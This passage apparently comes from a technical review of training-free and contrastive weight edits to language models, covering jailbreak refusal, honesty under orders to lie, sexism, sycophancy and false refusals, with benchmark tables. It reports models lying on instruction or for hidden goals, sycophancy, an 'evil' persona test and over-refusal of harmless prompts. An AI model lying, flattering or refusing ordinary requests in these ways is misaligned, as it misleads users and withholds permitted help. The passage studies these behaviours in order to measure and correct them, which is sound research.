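Some of this pattern could come from comparing units of different sizes. An attention block in Llama 2 7B adds up the outputs of 32 heads, and an MLP block adds up those of 11,008 neurons. If the $n$ parts of a sum have equal length and unrelated directions, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt n$ with the total, which is 0.18 for 32 parts and 0.01 for 11,008. A head therefore tends to pass a given cosine threshold much more easily than a neuron. Using separate values of $\rho$ for heads and neurons can correct for this, but in the range searched for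 Llama 2, the threshold was higher for neurons, at about 0.36 compared with 0.16 for heads.

A better test is to edit only heads or only neurons. Editing heads alone gave safety results close to the best joint edit, while editing neurons alone brought smaller gains and damaged ability sooner. For reasoning length, editing neurons worked better. In Qwen3 4B, editing heads had so little effect that Sun and colleagues left them out of the final search. They used a low threshold for neurons, so the edit changed many of them, but each only slightly. With $\rho=0.7$ and $a=0.1$, a neuron with a cosine of 0.10 gets a $\lambda$ of 0.05.

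This is good evidence about where their formula works best, but weaker evidence about where safety is located. Chen and colleagues found safety neurons in the MLPs of two of the same model families, and a search for columns along a refusal direction would probably miss them. Another reason for caution is that Wang and Veitch found that trained edits to random heads often worked as well as edits to selected ones, and Sun and colleagues report no comparison with random heads.

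### What happens without each part of the formula

The ablations replace one part of the formula at a time. Each cell gives the target score, then average ability, in per cent.

| Version | Llama 2 7B: refusal, ability | Llama 3 8B: truthfulness, ability |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.2, 28.0 | 53.1, 62.7 |
| Input direction: average activation | 87.9, 21.8 | 50.4, 25.3 |
| Input direction: the one W amplifies most | 66.4, 34.4 | 39.6, 65.1 |
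| Score: dot product instead of cosine | 15.4, 4.5 | 43.0, 44.4 |
| Highest scores kept, with a hard cut-off | 41.3, 18.6 | 51.3, 58.2 |
| No threshold | 0.05, 6.3 | 58.0, 0.0 |

Using the average activation as the input direction makes the push nearly the same for every text. This stops about as many jailbreaks in Llama 2, but both models lose more ability, and Llama 3 loses over half of its ability. TRNE, Beniwal and Singh's edit, uses an average input in much the same way, so this result supports the worry that its correction also affects harmless text.

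The input direction that $W$ amplifies most is unrelated to the behaviour, and using it for the edit has almost no effect on truthfulness in Llama 3. Replacing the cosine with a dot product is worse, because output sizes vary greatly between layers, so the layers with the largest outputs receive most of the editing.

Without the threshold, the edit changes every head and neuron, and both models in the table collapse. The total change may have been too large, so we can't conclude that spreading the edit out is harmful in itself. The threshold also isn't always necessary. Without it, Gemma 2 2B, the other model in the truthfulness test, scored 45.1% on ability and 58.0% on truthfulness, slightly better than the full method's 44.4% and 57.0%.

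None of the ablations replaces $v$ with a random direction, so they don't measure how much of the gain depends on having the right $v$. In three of them, Llama 2 refused a smaller share of jailbreaks than the 49.9% it refused before editing, so editing along $v$ isn't enough by itself to raise the refusal rate.

### Comparisons with fine-tuning and other editors

Sun and colleagues compared the edit with full fine-tuning and LoRA, both trained on the responses they had used to calculate the directions. Full fine-tuning increased refusals but often made the models refuse harmless questions too, and Mistral's ability dropped sharply. It improved truthfulness modestly but reduced ability somewhat, and on reasoning length it did about as well as activation steering. LoRA barely changed any of the three behaviours.

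These baselines are weak evidence of what fine-tuning can do. The training data contained only examples of the target behaviour, which for safety meant only refusals of harmful requests. Nothing in that data trains a model to keep answering ordinary questions. The obvious precaution would have been to mix in helpful answers to harmless requests, which were already available because the steering direction is calculated from both sets of examples. The LoRA baseline used rank one, the smallest possible, which may also explain why it had so little effect. There was no DPO baseline, although DPO is designed to learn from contrasting answers.

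AlphaEdit, a method for changing facts, did no better. It calculates an update to one MLP layer that should leave the layer's output unchanged on a set of harmless prompts. It raised the share of jailbreaks that Llama 2 7B refused from 49.9% to 50.3% and had no benefit for truthfulness in Llama 3. But in this comparison AlphaEdit edited only a layer a third of the way through the network, while the best Steer2Edit safety edits fall mainly on attention heads in later layers. The comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that a method for editing facts doesn't transfer directly to behaviour.

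Another baseline, designed to shorten reasoning, adds a direction and uses a formula to limit its strength so that it doesn't disturb the model's predictions. The limit was so strict that Qwen3's reasoning on MATH-500 grew slightly, from 6,675 tokens to 6,715. Unlike Steer2Edit, this baseline was not tuned by searching for the best strength.

### Whether a neuron is a sensible unit to edit

Editing one neuron for one behaviour makes most sense if the neuron has one job. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that interpretability researchers are mostly mistaken to doubt that neurons have one job. Researchers have long doubted it because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation. Cammarata estimates that in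 Qwen3 32B about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

The figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata notes that they depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For GPT-2 XL, an older model, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a lower estimate of about 70%, based on a sample of 500 neurons. Cammarata's team could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

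Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also worries that a neuron with a harmless meaning may play a different role in combination with others. Editing such a neuron could therefore have side effects that a description of each neuron on its own wouldn't reveal.

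For edits to output columns, a neuron's output matters more than what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and that a neuron's output has roughly the same meaning across most layers. The second finding gives some support to model surgery, which compares gate rows throughout the network with one probe. Steer2Edit depends less on this consistency because it calculates a new direction for every block.

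A neuron that writes only one concept at a time can still serve unrelated topics. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It is clean by this measure because it writes one concept, but editing its column would affect answers about both hacking and the Bible. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, similarly describes a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has to do with tornadoes. Testing an edit only on a neuron's usual topic would miss side effects on the rarer one.

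Other results suggest that neurons are useful in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations about as compactly as sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations into interpretable features. In a follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) treat a neuron's column as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. They picked neurons by what activates them and what they write, and found that these steered models about as well as trained methods did. Steer2Edit checks only what a neuron writes, through the cosine with $v$, and not which texts activate it.

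Cammarata's separate count for each pole also points to a weakness in the importance score. For a neuron with column $d$, the score $\cos(v,\,d\mu)$ depends on the mean activation $\mu$ only through its sign, so a mean of 0.001 leads to the same edit as a mean of 1. If a neuron is strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others, its mean can be close to zero, and a few more examples of either kind could reverse the edit.

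Even if the mean is reliable, a neuron's two poles share one column, so any change to the column that moves the output towards refusal at one pole moves it away at the other. If the poles have different functions, an editor would have to change the gate or up row instead, or leave the neuron alone. This matters more for the reasoning edits, which change many neurons, than for the safety edits, which mostly change attention heads, although the evidence that neurons are clean doesn't cover heads.

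## Rescaling weights to reduce lying and sexism on instruction

Steer2Edit and the other edits so far rely on a direction in the model's activations. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead measure each entry of the vectors that the weight matrices multiply. They compare how active each entry is when a prompt orders a false answer and when it orders a true one, then shrink, delete or reverse the weights attached to the entries that differ most. They want the model to answer truthfully even when ordered to lie. The model would give the right answer here if asked plainly, unlike in Steer2Edit's truthfulness edits to attention heads, which dealt with popular misconceptions. A second version of the edit targets orders to be sexist.

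### Scoring weights with 25 questions

The edit for lying starts from 25 general-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is. Each question appears in prompts that ask for a false answer (the set F) and in prompts that ask for a true one (the set T). Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues record the model's activations while it reads these prompts. The model doesn't have to answer, so there are no replies to label at this stage.

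Input channel $j$ of a matrix $W$ is the $j$-th entry of the vector that $W$ multiplies. To measure its activity on a prompt, they square the entry at every token, add up the squares and take the square root. Averaging this norm over the prompts in each set gives $\bar n_j^F$ and $\bar n_j^T$. The contrast for the channel is

$$c_j=\frac{r\,\bar n_j^F-\bar n_j^T}{1+r}.$$

For lying, $r$ is 0.37, so activity under F gets a weight of about 0.27 and activity under T a weight of about 0.73. A channel with an activity of 3 under orders to lie and 1 under orders to be truthful gets a contrast of $0.27\times3-0.73\times1=+0.08$. With activities of 2 and 1, the contrast is $-0.19$, even though the channel is twice as active under orders to lie. The contrast is positive only if activity under F is more than $1/r$, or about 2.7, times activity under T.

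Each weight's score is its size times the contrast of its channel:

$$s_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,c_j .$$

In the channel with a contrast of 0.08, a weight of −0.5 scores 0.04 and a weight of 0.1 scores 0.008. The edit selects the top-scoring 4% of weights in each attention and MLP matrix and multiplies them by $1+\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of −0.5 halves a weight, −1 sets it to zero, and −1.25 turns a weight of 0.5 into −0.125. The settings chosen for the main lying tests all set the selected weights to zero or slightly reverse them.

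The edit is effectively smaller than 4% of the weights. Only 0.1 to 0.8% of the weights are in channels with a positive contrast, and the rest of the 4% are mostly weights close to zero. Editing only the weights with positive scores made the models as honest on average as the full edit did, while editing only the others had almost no effect.

### Coordinates instead of a direction

Scoring each channel separately can miss a difference that a probe would find. Suppose a vector is $(4,-4)$ when the model is told to be truthful and $(5,-3)$ when it is told to lie. Its dot product with the direction $(1,1)$ rises from 0 to 2, which separates the two cases. But the first channel's activity rises by only a quarter and the second's falls, so neither has a positive contrast. The norm also ignores signs, so it stays the same when a channel changes from +3 to −3.

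This may explain which matrices the edit affects. In a related experiment on prompt formats, all the weights with positive scores were in attention output matrices and MLP down matrices, rather than in the matrices that read the residual stream. A behaviour is unlikely to line up with single entries of the residual stream, because its axes are arbitrary. The inputs to a down matrix, however, are the activations of individual neurons, and a neuron can be nearly inactive until a particular pattern appears. For MLPs, the method therefore amounts to choosing neurons by what activates them, regardless of what they write. Steer2Edit does not use information about what activates the neurons.

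What the method gains is some protection for the truthful case. With the input held fixed, the edit changes the $i$-th output by $\alpha\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, summed over the selected weights. By the triangle inequality, the average size of this change over a set of prompts is at most

$$|\alpha|\sum_j |W_{ij}|\,\bar n_j .$$

If every selected channel has a positive contrast, then $\bar n_j^T<0.37\,\bar n_j^F$, so the upper limit on the change for truthful prompts is less than 37% of the limit for prompts that tell the model to lie. The actual changes may have a different ratio. The truthful prompts are short trivia questions, so the limit doesn't cover text such as stories or code, where the same channels may be active.

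### Set-difference selection

The score comes from research on making models smaller. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Wanda, a method for deleting the weights that matter least. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the activity of its input channel and deletes the weights with the lowest products. Weight size alone is a poor guide because a few entries of a large model's hidden states are about 100 times larger than the rest, and even a small weight on such an entry can have a large effect.

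*Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) looked for weights specific to mathematics by taking those at the top of this ranking on maths problems and excluding any that also scored highly on other text. Multiplying the remaining weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, raised GSM8K scores by 4 to 17% without a meaningful loss in reading comprehension or general knowledge.

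Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) applied this set-difference rule to pairs of short instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", in *CreativityNeuro*. Amplifying the selected weights made six models' answers more varied but lowered their MMLU scores by 3.1 points on average. When they also excluded weights that were important for MMLU questions, the average score fell by another 0.7 points, even though the edit changed only about half as many weights. They take this as evidence that the same weights serve both creative variety and factual reasoning, though they note that the scoring method could explain the result.

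The set-difference rule depends on two cut-offs, which can lead to odd choices. In this example, a weight qualifies for either list if its size times its channel's activity is at least 2.

| Weight size | Activity under F and T | Size × activity | Set difference | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | selected | 0.08 |
| 2.5 | 3 and 1 | 7.5 and 2.5 | rejected | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.1 and 1.9 | 2.1 and 1.9 | selected | −0.82 |

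Set difference excludes the second weight because it is on both lists, even though its channel responds strongly to orders to lie. It selects the third, whose channel hardly distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. The graded score of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues avoids both problems. In their experiments, the two rules selected almost entirely different weights.

### Honesty under orders to lie

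The edit was tested on two benchmarks. LIARS' BENCH includes 537 items in which a system prompt orders the model to deceive the user about a factual statement. AI Liar has 1,012 general-knowledge questions from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), combined here with instructions to lie. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the unedited model gives when not told to lie, which separates lying from ignorance.

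The baselines were activation steering at one layer, a system prompt instructing the model to be honest, and a weight edit using set-difference selection. The table shows the percentage of honest replies on the half of each benchmark that was not used to choose settings.

| Model | LIARS' BENCH: before → after | Best alternative | AI Liar: before → after | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
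| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 → 87.7 | 83.3, steering | 27.7 → 90.5 | 88.8, steering |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.4 → 90.8 | 82.6, set difference | 47.8 → 78.5 | 68.5, steering |
| Falcon3 3B | 80.9 → 90.8 | 84.2, steering | 73.3 → 79.0 | 77.8, set difference |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51.1 → 72.5 | 69.1, honest prompt | 65.1 → 84.3 | 82.8, steering |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81.7 → 94.4 | 92.7, honest prompt | 66.5 → 81.7 | 77.5, steering |
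| Published average | 63.0 → 84.9 | 78.7, steering | 54.5 → 79.4 | 74.8, steering |

The improvement over the unedited models is large, but the lead over the alternatives is much smaller. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues call this lead significant on three of the five models. That holds on LIARS' BENCH, where the lead is clear for Llama, Phi and Falcon, but on AI Liar it is clear only for Phi and Falcon.

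The published averages for the edit match the results for OLMo 2 1B, not the printed OLMo row. With that row, the averages after editing would be 87.2% and 82.8%. The edit has no dependable lead over the honest prompt on OLMo at either size. In a separate study of model size, the edited 7B model was honest 60.3% of the time on LIARS' BENCH, compared with 77.5% for the honest prompt, and the two methods were about level on the 1B model.

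Some of the lead also comes from a larger search. For each model and benchmark, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose among 30 settings (five sets of prompts at six strengths), compared with 15 for steering and three for the honest prompt. Some prompt sets order a lie outright, while others present the false answer as fiction or an honest mistake. When the researchers used the single best prompt set for all five models, the lead over the strongest alternative shrank to 1.8 points on LIARS' BENCH, which could be chance, and disappeared on AI Liar.

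Steering might also work better if applied to more than one layer. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) spread steering across many layers, making it strongest at a chosen depth, and beat single-layer steering in six of seven models. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tried a simpler multi-layer version, which narrowed the edit's lead on LIARS' BENCH to 4.2 points, but the edit still led by 5.3 points on AI Liar.

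Grading is another source of uncertainty. An early keyword-based grader favoured the edit by about 30 points, until a language model was added to judge unclear replies. The AI Liar results still rely on keywords, though matching a known answer should be easier than interpreting a comment on a statement. In a small human check of LIARS' BENCH replies, the final grader overrated the honesty of steered and prompted models by 25 points or more, but not that of edited ones. The edit's lead on that benchmark could therefore be larger than the table shows.

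### What makes the selection work

Set difference did worse than the graded score even with the same prompts, strengths and checks. On the four models where every variant had a usable setting, honesty on LIARS' BENCH was 13.6 points higher with the graded score. But set difference did better on OLMo 2 7B in the study of model size.

The method has to compare activity under both conditions. Scoring weights by their activity under only one condition selected large weights that all of the model's behaviour depends on, and perplexity at least doubled. The threshold $r$ also matters. With $r$ at 0.2, the best setting for Llama reached only 60.9% honesty on the validation half, compared with 94.1% at 0.37. With $r$ at 1, a channel qualifies if it is even slightly more active when the model is told to lie, and halving the selected weights ruined the model.

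This study has a good control for selection, unlike several discussed earlier. Deleting random weights of similar size changed the rate of lying by 0.3 points on average across five models, and an edit built from two sets of truthful prompts changed it by 0.1. An edit built from explicit orders to lie cut lying by 13.5 points, one built from prompts that framed the falsehood as a mistake cut it by 18.3, and one built from fiction prompts cut it by 22.2. The edit therefore seems to weaken obedience to orders to state something false, rather than an intention to deceive.

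The edit acts mainly while the model reads the instruction. Editing only the first half or so of the layers preserved 95% of the effect in Llama, Phi and Qwen2.5 7B. Edits built from activations during the answer worked much less well.

### Seven prompt formats

An order to lie can reach a model in many ways, so Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built edits from one prompt format and tested them on others. They put 1,302 facts into seven formats. In three, the order appears in the system prompt, the user's message or a retrieved document. In three others, the model must give a multiple-choice answer, a one-word verdict or a paragraph. In the last, the model gave a false answer earlier in the conversation, and the user asks again.

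For each format, they used 200 pairs of prompts to build a weight edit and a steering vector. This table gives the percentage of honest replies. The single-turn results exclude the format used to build the edit or vector.

| Model | Single-turn: unedited / steering / edit | Multi-turn: unedited / steering / edit |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 72.9 / 90.5 / 94.6 | 68.0 / 71.9 / 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4 / 63.5 / 97.0 | 21.4 / 71.5 / 90.3 |
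| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.3 / 93.7 / 97.9 | 60.7 / 82.6 / 86.5 |
| Falcon3 3B | 84.7 / 86.0 / 93.6 | 58.4 / 52.0 / 51.3 |

The single-turn results are the strongest evidence for the edit. Its average of 95.8% is close to the 97.1% that the unedited models achieve when told to answer truthfully. In Llama, the choice of format changed steering's average success by 29.5 points but the edit's by only 2.6. The edit acts on many layers and the steering vector on only one, so this comparison doesn't show that weights are a better place to intervene than activations.

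The multi-turn results are mixed, and the edit makes Phi and Falcon slightly less honest. Once a false answer is in the conversation, a model can repeat it without again following the instruction to lie, so weakening its response to that instruction may not help.

These edits also differ from those in the main tests, which were built from 25 questions. On another multi-turn test, the main edits for Llama, Phi and Falcon did 16 to 30 points worse than the alternatives. Yet when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built a Llama edit from 200 pairs and ran it on LIARS' BENCH, it scored 85.4% for honesty, compared with 93.5% for the edit built from 25 questions. The settings that do best on the main benchmark evidently don't transfer best.

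### Orders to be sexist

For sexism, the prompts combine 25 questions about gender with instructions to answer in a sexist or a fair way. The contrast is weaker than for lying, so $r$ was chosen separately for each model and ranged from 0.37 to 0.6. The test has 116 items, again with the instruction in the system prompt. The models are the same as for lying, except that OLMo 2 1B replaces the 7B version.

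The edit reduced sexist replies from 57.9% to 24.3% on average. A fairness system prompt reduced them to 30.2%, and steering reduced them only to 50.9%. The edit's average advantage over the fairness prompt is statistically significant, but OLMo is the only individual model with a significant difference.

Combining the edit with the fairness prompt worked much better than either alone, leaving 11.9% of replies sexist. In Llama, the edit failed on 38 items and the prompt on 44, but only 19 items were common to both, and the combination failed on six. When told to belittle women and asked whether they can be good software architects, the edited Llama ignored the instruction and replied that they can be excellent ones.

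Human raters found a smaller benefit than the automated grader did. On a sample weighted to represent the test set, they found sexist content in 53% of the unedited models' replies, 48% with the fairness prompt and 38% with the edit. The automated grader's figures were 55%, 30% and 26%. With 40 replies per condition, the differences between the human raters' figures could be due to chance.

The Llama edit for sexism also made the model more honest, although its prompts contain nothing about lying. On LIARS' BENCH, the share of honest replies almost doubled, from 37.9% to 74.7%. On AI Liar, it was 27.8% before the edit and 76.3% after it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues infer that the edit removes part of a shared mechanism for following orders to produce content the model would otherwise avoid. If so, the edit could also affect how the model responds to unusual but harmless orders.

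### Effects on ability and ordinary requests

When choosing settings, they allowed perplexity to rise by up to 15%. Edits that passed this check still did a good deal of damage. The edits for lying lowered MMLU by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 in Llama. Steering lowered it by only 1.8 points on average, but by nearly as much as the edits in Llama. On a sample of questions that the unedited Llama had answered correctly, the edited model's accuracy was 32 points lower. Such a sample exaggerates the loss because accuracy on it can only fall. However, deleting random weights lowered Llama's accuracy by less than one point on the same test.

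A milder edit can avoid some of this. When every method also had to stay within two points of the original MMLU score on the validation half, the edit still did clearly better on average than the other methods on both lying benchmarks.

The edits also made models worse at following instructions. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, fell by 6.2 points on average and by 12 in Phi. The edits for sexism made some models worse at following harmless instructions about style, such as writing like a pirate. In a test of only 24 such instructions, the share followed fell from 95.8% to 79.2% in Llama and from 87.5% to 66.7% in Qwen2.5.

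The edit to reduce lying conflicts most clearly with writing fiction. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues asked for false statements in 150 legitimate contexts, such as a story whose character believes something untrue. The edited Llama complied with 68.0% of these requests, down from 96.7% before the edit, and with only 54% in role-play. Compliance fell by 8 to 12 points in Falcon, Phi and Qwen2.5 and rose slightly in OLMo 2 1B. When the edited models didn't comply, they rarely refused and more often stated the true fact or had the character admit the mistake.

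The method itself partly causes this side effect. The edit chosen for Llama on LIARS' BENCH came from prompts that asked for wrong answers in a fictional scenario, so it targeted compliance with fiction. Adding ordinary requests for fiction to the reference prompts might make the edit more selective, but such additions don't always work, as Schapiro and colleagues found when they tried to protect MMLU performance.

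### Lies that nobody ordered

The edit also works against some other orders to lie. When the order was hidden in a retrieved document, edited models were on average 7.2 points more honest than models using the comparison methods. When the order was translated into Spanish or Chinese, edited Phi stayed honest 93 to 94% of the time, but steering or an honest prompt did better than the edit in Qwen2.5 3B and OLMo 2 1B.

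The edit doesn't help when a model lies without being told to. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The edit left the rate of lying unchanged in the MASK scenarios where the model has an incentive to lie but isn't told to. In a similar part of LIARS' BENCH, where an honest answer might help someone do harm, Llama's honesty rose only from 4.4% to 5.4%.

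Activation steering can affect such lies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three forms of steering raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest on questions about known and provided facts, both of which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues class as incentive-driven. Llama 3.3 70B is much larger than the edited model, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that their choice of prompts limits the edit more than the model does. The prompts contrast two instructions, so they can only identify weights that respond to instructions.

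### Compute and the missing fine-tuning baseline

Building one edit for a model with eight billion weights takes under two minutes on a single graphics card. Testing one setting on LIARS' BENCH takes about ten minutes, so testing all 30 settings would take around five hours. The search requires about 22,000 graded validation replies per model.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did not compare the edit with fine-tuning because, they say, fine-tuning for honesty needs labelled replies and gradients, which puts its resource needs in a different class. This difference holds for building the edit, but the search for its settings also depends on thousands of graded replies, so the difference is less clear-cut than they suggest.

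Fine-tuning would probably have been a strong competitor to the weight edit. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude models that lied for reasons such as a hidden goal or a user's harmful intent. Fine-tuning them to respond honestly to prompts that encourage deception raised average honesty from 27% to 52%, and adding honesty prompts raised it to 65%. Steering did worse. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that fine-tuning on general honesty data was among the most reliable ways to get truthful answers from Qwen3 models about topics censored in China. In both studies, training on unrelated examples reduced lies the models had not been instructed to tell, the kind that the weight edit left unchanged.

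## Using small fine-tunes or a probe-based training signal instead

A weight edit can also come from training. One way is to fine-tune two copies of a model towards opposite behaviours and use the difference between their weights as the edit. Another is to keep the probe and train the model to lower the probe's score. Both use gradients, unlike most of the edits described so far, and the second raises the question of whether a probe can still be trusted after it has been used to change a model.

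### From task vectors to contrasting pairs

Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, presented at ICLR in 2023. They fine-tune a model with weights $\theta_0$ on some task to get $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, and call the difference a task vector:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_0,\qquad \theta'=\theta_0+\lambda\tau .$$

A positive $\lambda$ strengthens what the fine-tune taught, and a negative one weakens it. Adding several task vectors could improve a model on several tasks at once. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists subtraction as a way to reduce toxic language and bias, although subtraction reduced Llama 2's general ability more than model surgery did.

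A task vector contains everything the fine-tune learned. A model trained on toxic comments also learns to write short, informal comments, and subtracting the vector weakens that too. Damirchi and colleagues remove what a toxic vector shares with other fine-tunes before subtracting it. Their method works better with more fine-tunes to compare. With only two, general ability fell fastest as they subtracted more of the vector.

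Fierro and Roger get a similar benefit from one well-chosen companion. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), presented at ICLR 2026, they fine-tune the model once on answers that show a behaviour and once on answers that show its opposite. Let $s$ be the weight change that both runs share, and $p$ and $q$ the changes specific to each. Then

$$w=\theta_+-\theta_-=(\theta_0+s+p)-(\theta_0+s+q)=p-q,\qquad \theta'=\theta_0+\alpha w .$$

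Suppose the weights have two entries, one for answer format and one for the behaviour. If the two runs change them by $(3,2)$ and $(3,-1)$, the difference is $(0,3)$, so the format change cancels. Subtracting only the first run's task vector would also move the format entry by −3.

The cancellation works only if both runs learn the shared material in the same weights. It also doesn't remove any other difference between the two sets of answers. If flattering answers are longer than blunt ones, $w$ will partly encode length as well as flattery.

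Fierro and Roger make the training data by having the model answer simple questions under a system prompt that asks for a trait or its opposite. They remove the system prompt before training, so the model has to learn the trait itself. The fine-tunes use LoRA, and the resulting vector can edit either the original model or a later fine-tune of it. Fierro and Roger suggest that adding the vector works because the changes are so small that the model responds almost linearly.

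### Sycophancy, misalignment and lost refusals

Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering along persona vectors, which are differences of means for character traits. They first tested sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. On questions quite unlike the training data, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the model's claims as well as its tone.

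They also tested sycophancy learned during fine-tuning. They trained a model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user suggests an answer. The suggestion is always right in training, so the model can learn to trust the user instead of doing the calculation. In the test, the suggestion is always wrong. Weight steering again corrected this sycophancy better than activation steering did.

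To test misalignment, they steered models towards an "evil" persona and asked multiple-choice questions about whether to act ethically. Weight steering carried over better than activation steering when the models answered directly. When the models reasoned first, the results depended heavily on the exact format, but activation steering more often produced reasoning that disagreed with the final answer.

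In the refusal test, a model had been trained never to refuse GSM8K's arithmetic problems. The aim was to restore its refusals using only a narrow set of blatantly harmful questions. The test used harmful questions worded like arithmetic problems. Weight steering restored refusals on these questions, but activation steering with the same data did not. Mixing the refusal examples into the original training also generalised surprisingly well, so ordinary fine-tuning was a strong alternative to weight steering.

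These results favour the two fine-tunes over persona vectors, but they don't show that weights are a better place to intervene than activations, because gradient descent found the weight vector, while a persona vector is a difference of average activations. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained interventions on activations. These interventions had 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the model has weights, and came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on average.

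Adila and colleagues also compared the effects that shifting activations and changing weights can produce. For small changes, shifting an MLP's input acts much like changing its gate and up matrices, but it can't reproduce a change to the down matrix, which adds $\Delta W_{\text{down}}\,m$ to the output, where $m$ is the vector of neuron activations. A shift applied after the block can reproduce this effect, but it acts on the sum of the block's output and the stream that bypassed the block, whereas a weight change can alter only the block's output.

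For character traits, the extra flexibility of weights may matter little. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) examined LoRA fine-tunes for four traits in 18 models. Replacing the LoRA's output at each adapted matrix with a constant vector, the same for every token, preserved 88% of the change in behaviour. A small fine-tune for a trait therefore appears to act largely like activation steering at many places at once, with vectors learned in training.

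### A separate test on refusal

Kasliwal and colleagues independently tested contrastive weight steering. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to begin its answers to harmful prompts with a refusal and another to begin them with agreement. They also tried a restricted version, in which both fine-tunes could change only the MLP output channels that most affect whether the model refuses or complies, under 5% of its weights.

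The table gives results for Gemma 3 4B. Each cell shows the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

| Type of request | Unedited | Weight steering, α = 1.0 | Weight steering, α = 1.5 | Restricted version | Refusal-only fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.4, 34.8 | 2.2, 83.6 | 7.8, 96.0 | 2.8, 90.8 | 57.0, 99.8 |
| Hate | 0.4, 64.6 | 1.0, 86.4 | 1.4, 92.4 | 1.2, 91.0 | 18.6, 99.6 |
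| Health advice | 0.4, 4.6 | 4.2, 47.2 | 40.2, 89.0 | 9.6, 52.2 | 83.4, 99.4 |
| Legal advice | 0.4, 1.0 | 3.2, 23.8 | 34.4, 81.8 | 11.2, 36.8 | 90.8, 99.2 |
| Sexual content | 0.4, 8.0 | 3.6, 83.0 | 32.2, 99.0 | 3.2, 74.2 | 68.6, 99.6 |

At a strength of 1.0, contrastive weight steering is quite selective. The health edit makes the model refuse 4% of harmless prompts, while activation steering made the same model refuse 68%. But the health edit's false refusals rise to 40% at a strength of 1.5 and 89% at 2.0. The almost linear response that Fierro and Roger rely on therefore has a limit, which an editor has to find by testing.

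Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that restricting the edit makes it more selective, but for Gemma they compare their restricted version with unrestricted steering at a strength of 1.5. At 1.0, unrestricted steering is about as good as the restricted version. It refuses more harmful sexual requests with nearly the same rate of false refusals, and does slightly worse on crime. A fair comparison would tune the strength of unrestricted steering for each type of request, as they did for their own version.

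They also tested the restriction by editing the lowest-ranked channels instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered refusals of harmful requests by 20 points on average, but the edited model refused fewer harmless requests in four of the five categories. A stronger edit to those channels might have closed some of the gap. In Gemma, editing the lowest-ranked channels produced refusal rates of 87.0% for hate and 70.6% for sexual content, close to the results for the highest-ranked ones.

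The refusal-only column shows what the second fine-tune, on compliance, contributes. This baseline is fine-tuned on about 700 harmful prompts paired with refusals, with no examples of helpful answers. Across six models and five categories, it refused 93 to 100% of harmful prompts but also 19 to 99% of harmless ones. Contrastive steering at a strength of 1.0 amounts to doing a similar refusal fine-tune and then subtracting the weight change produced by the compliance fine-tune.

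False refusals almost disappear after that subtraction, although removing a push towards compliance might be expected to make over-refusal worse. This may be because the two runs share something harmful, perhaps a habit of opening every answer with a stock phrase, which the subtraction cancels. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two methods' training settings may have differed in other ways.

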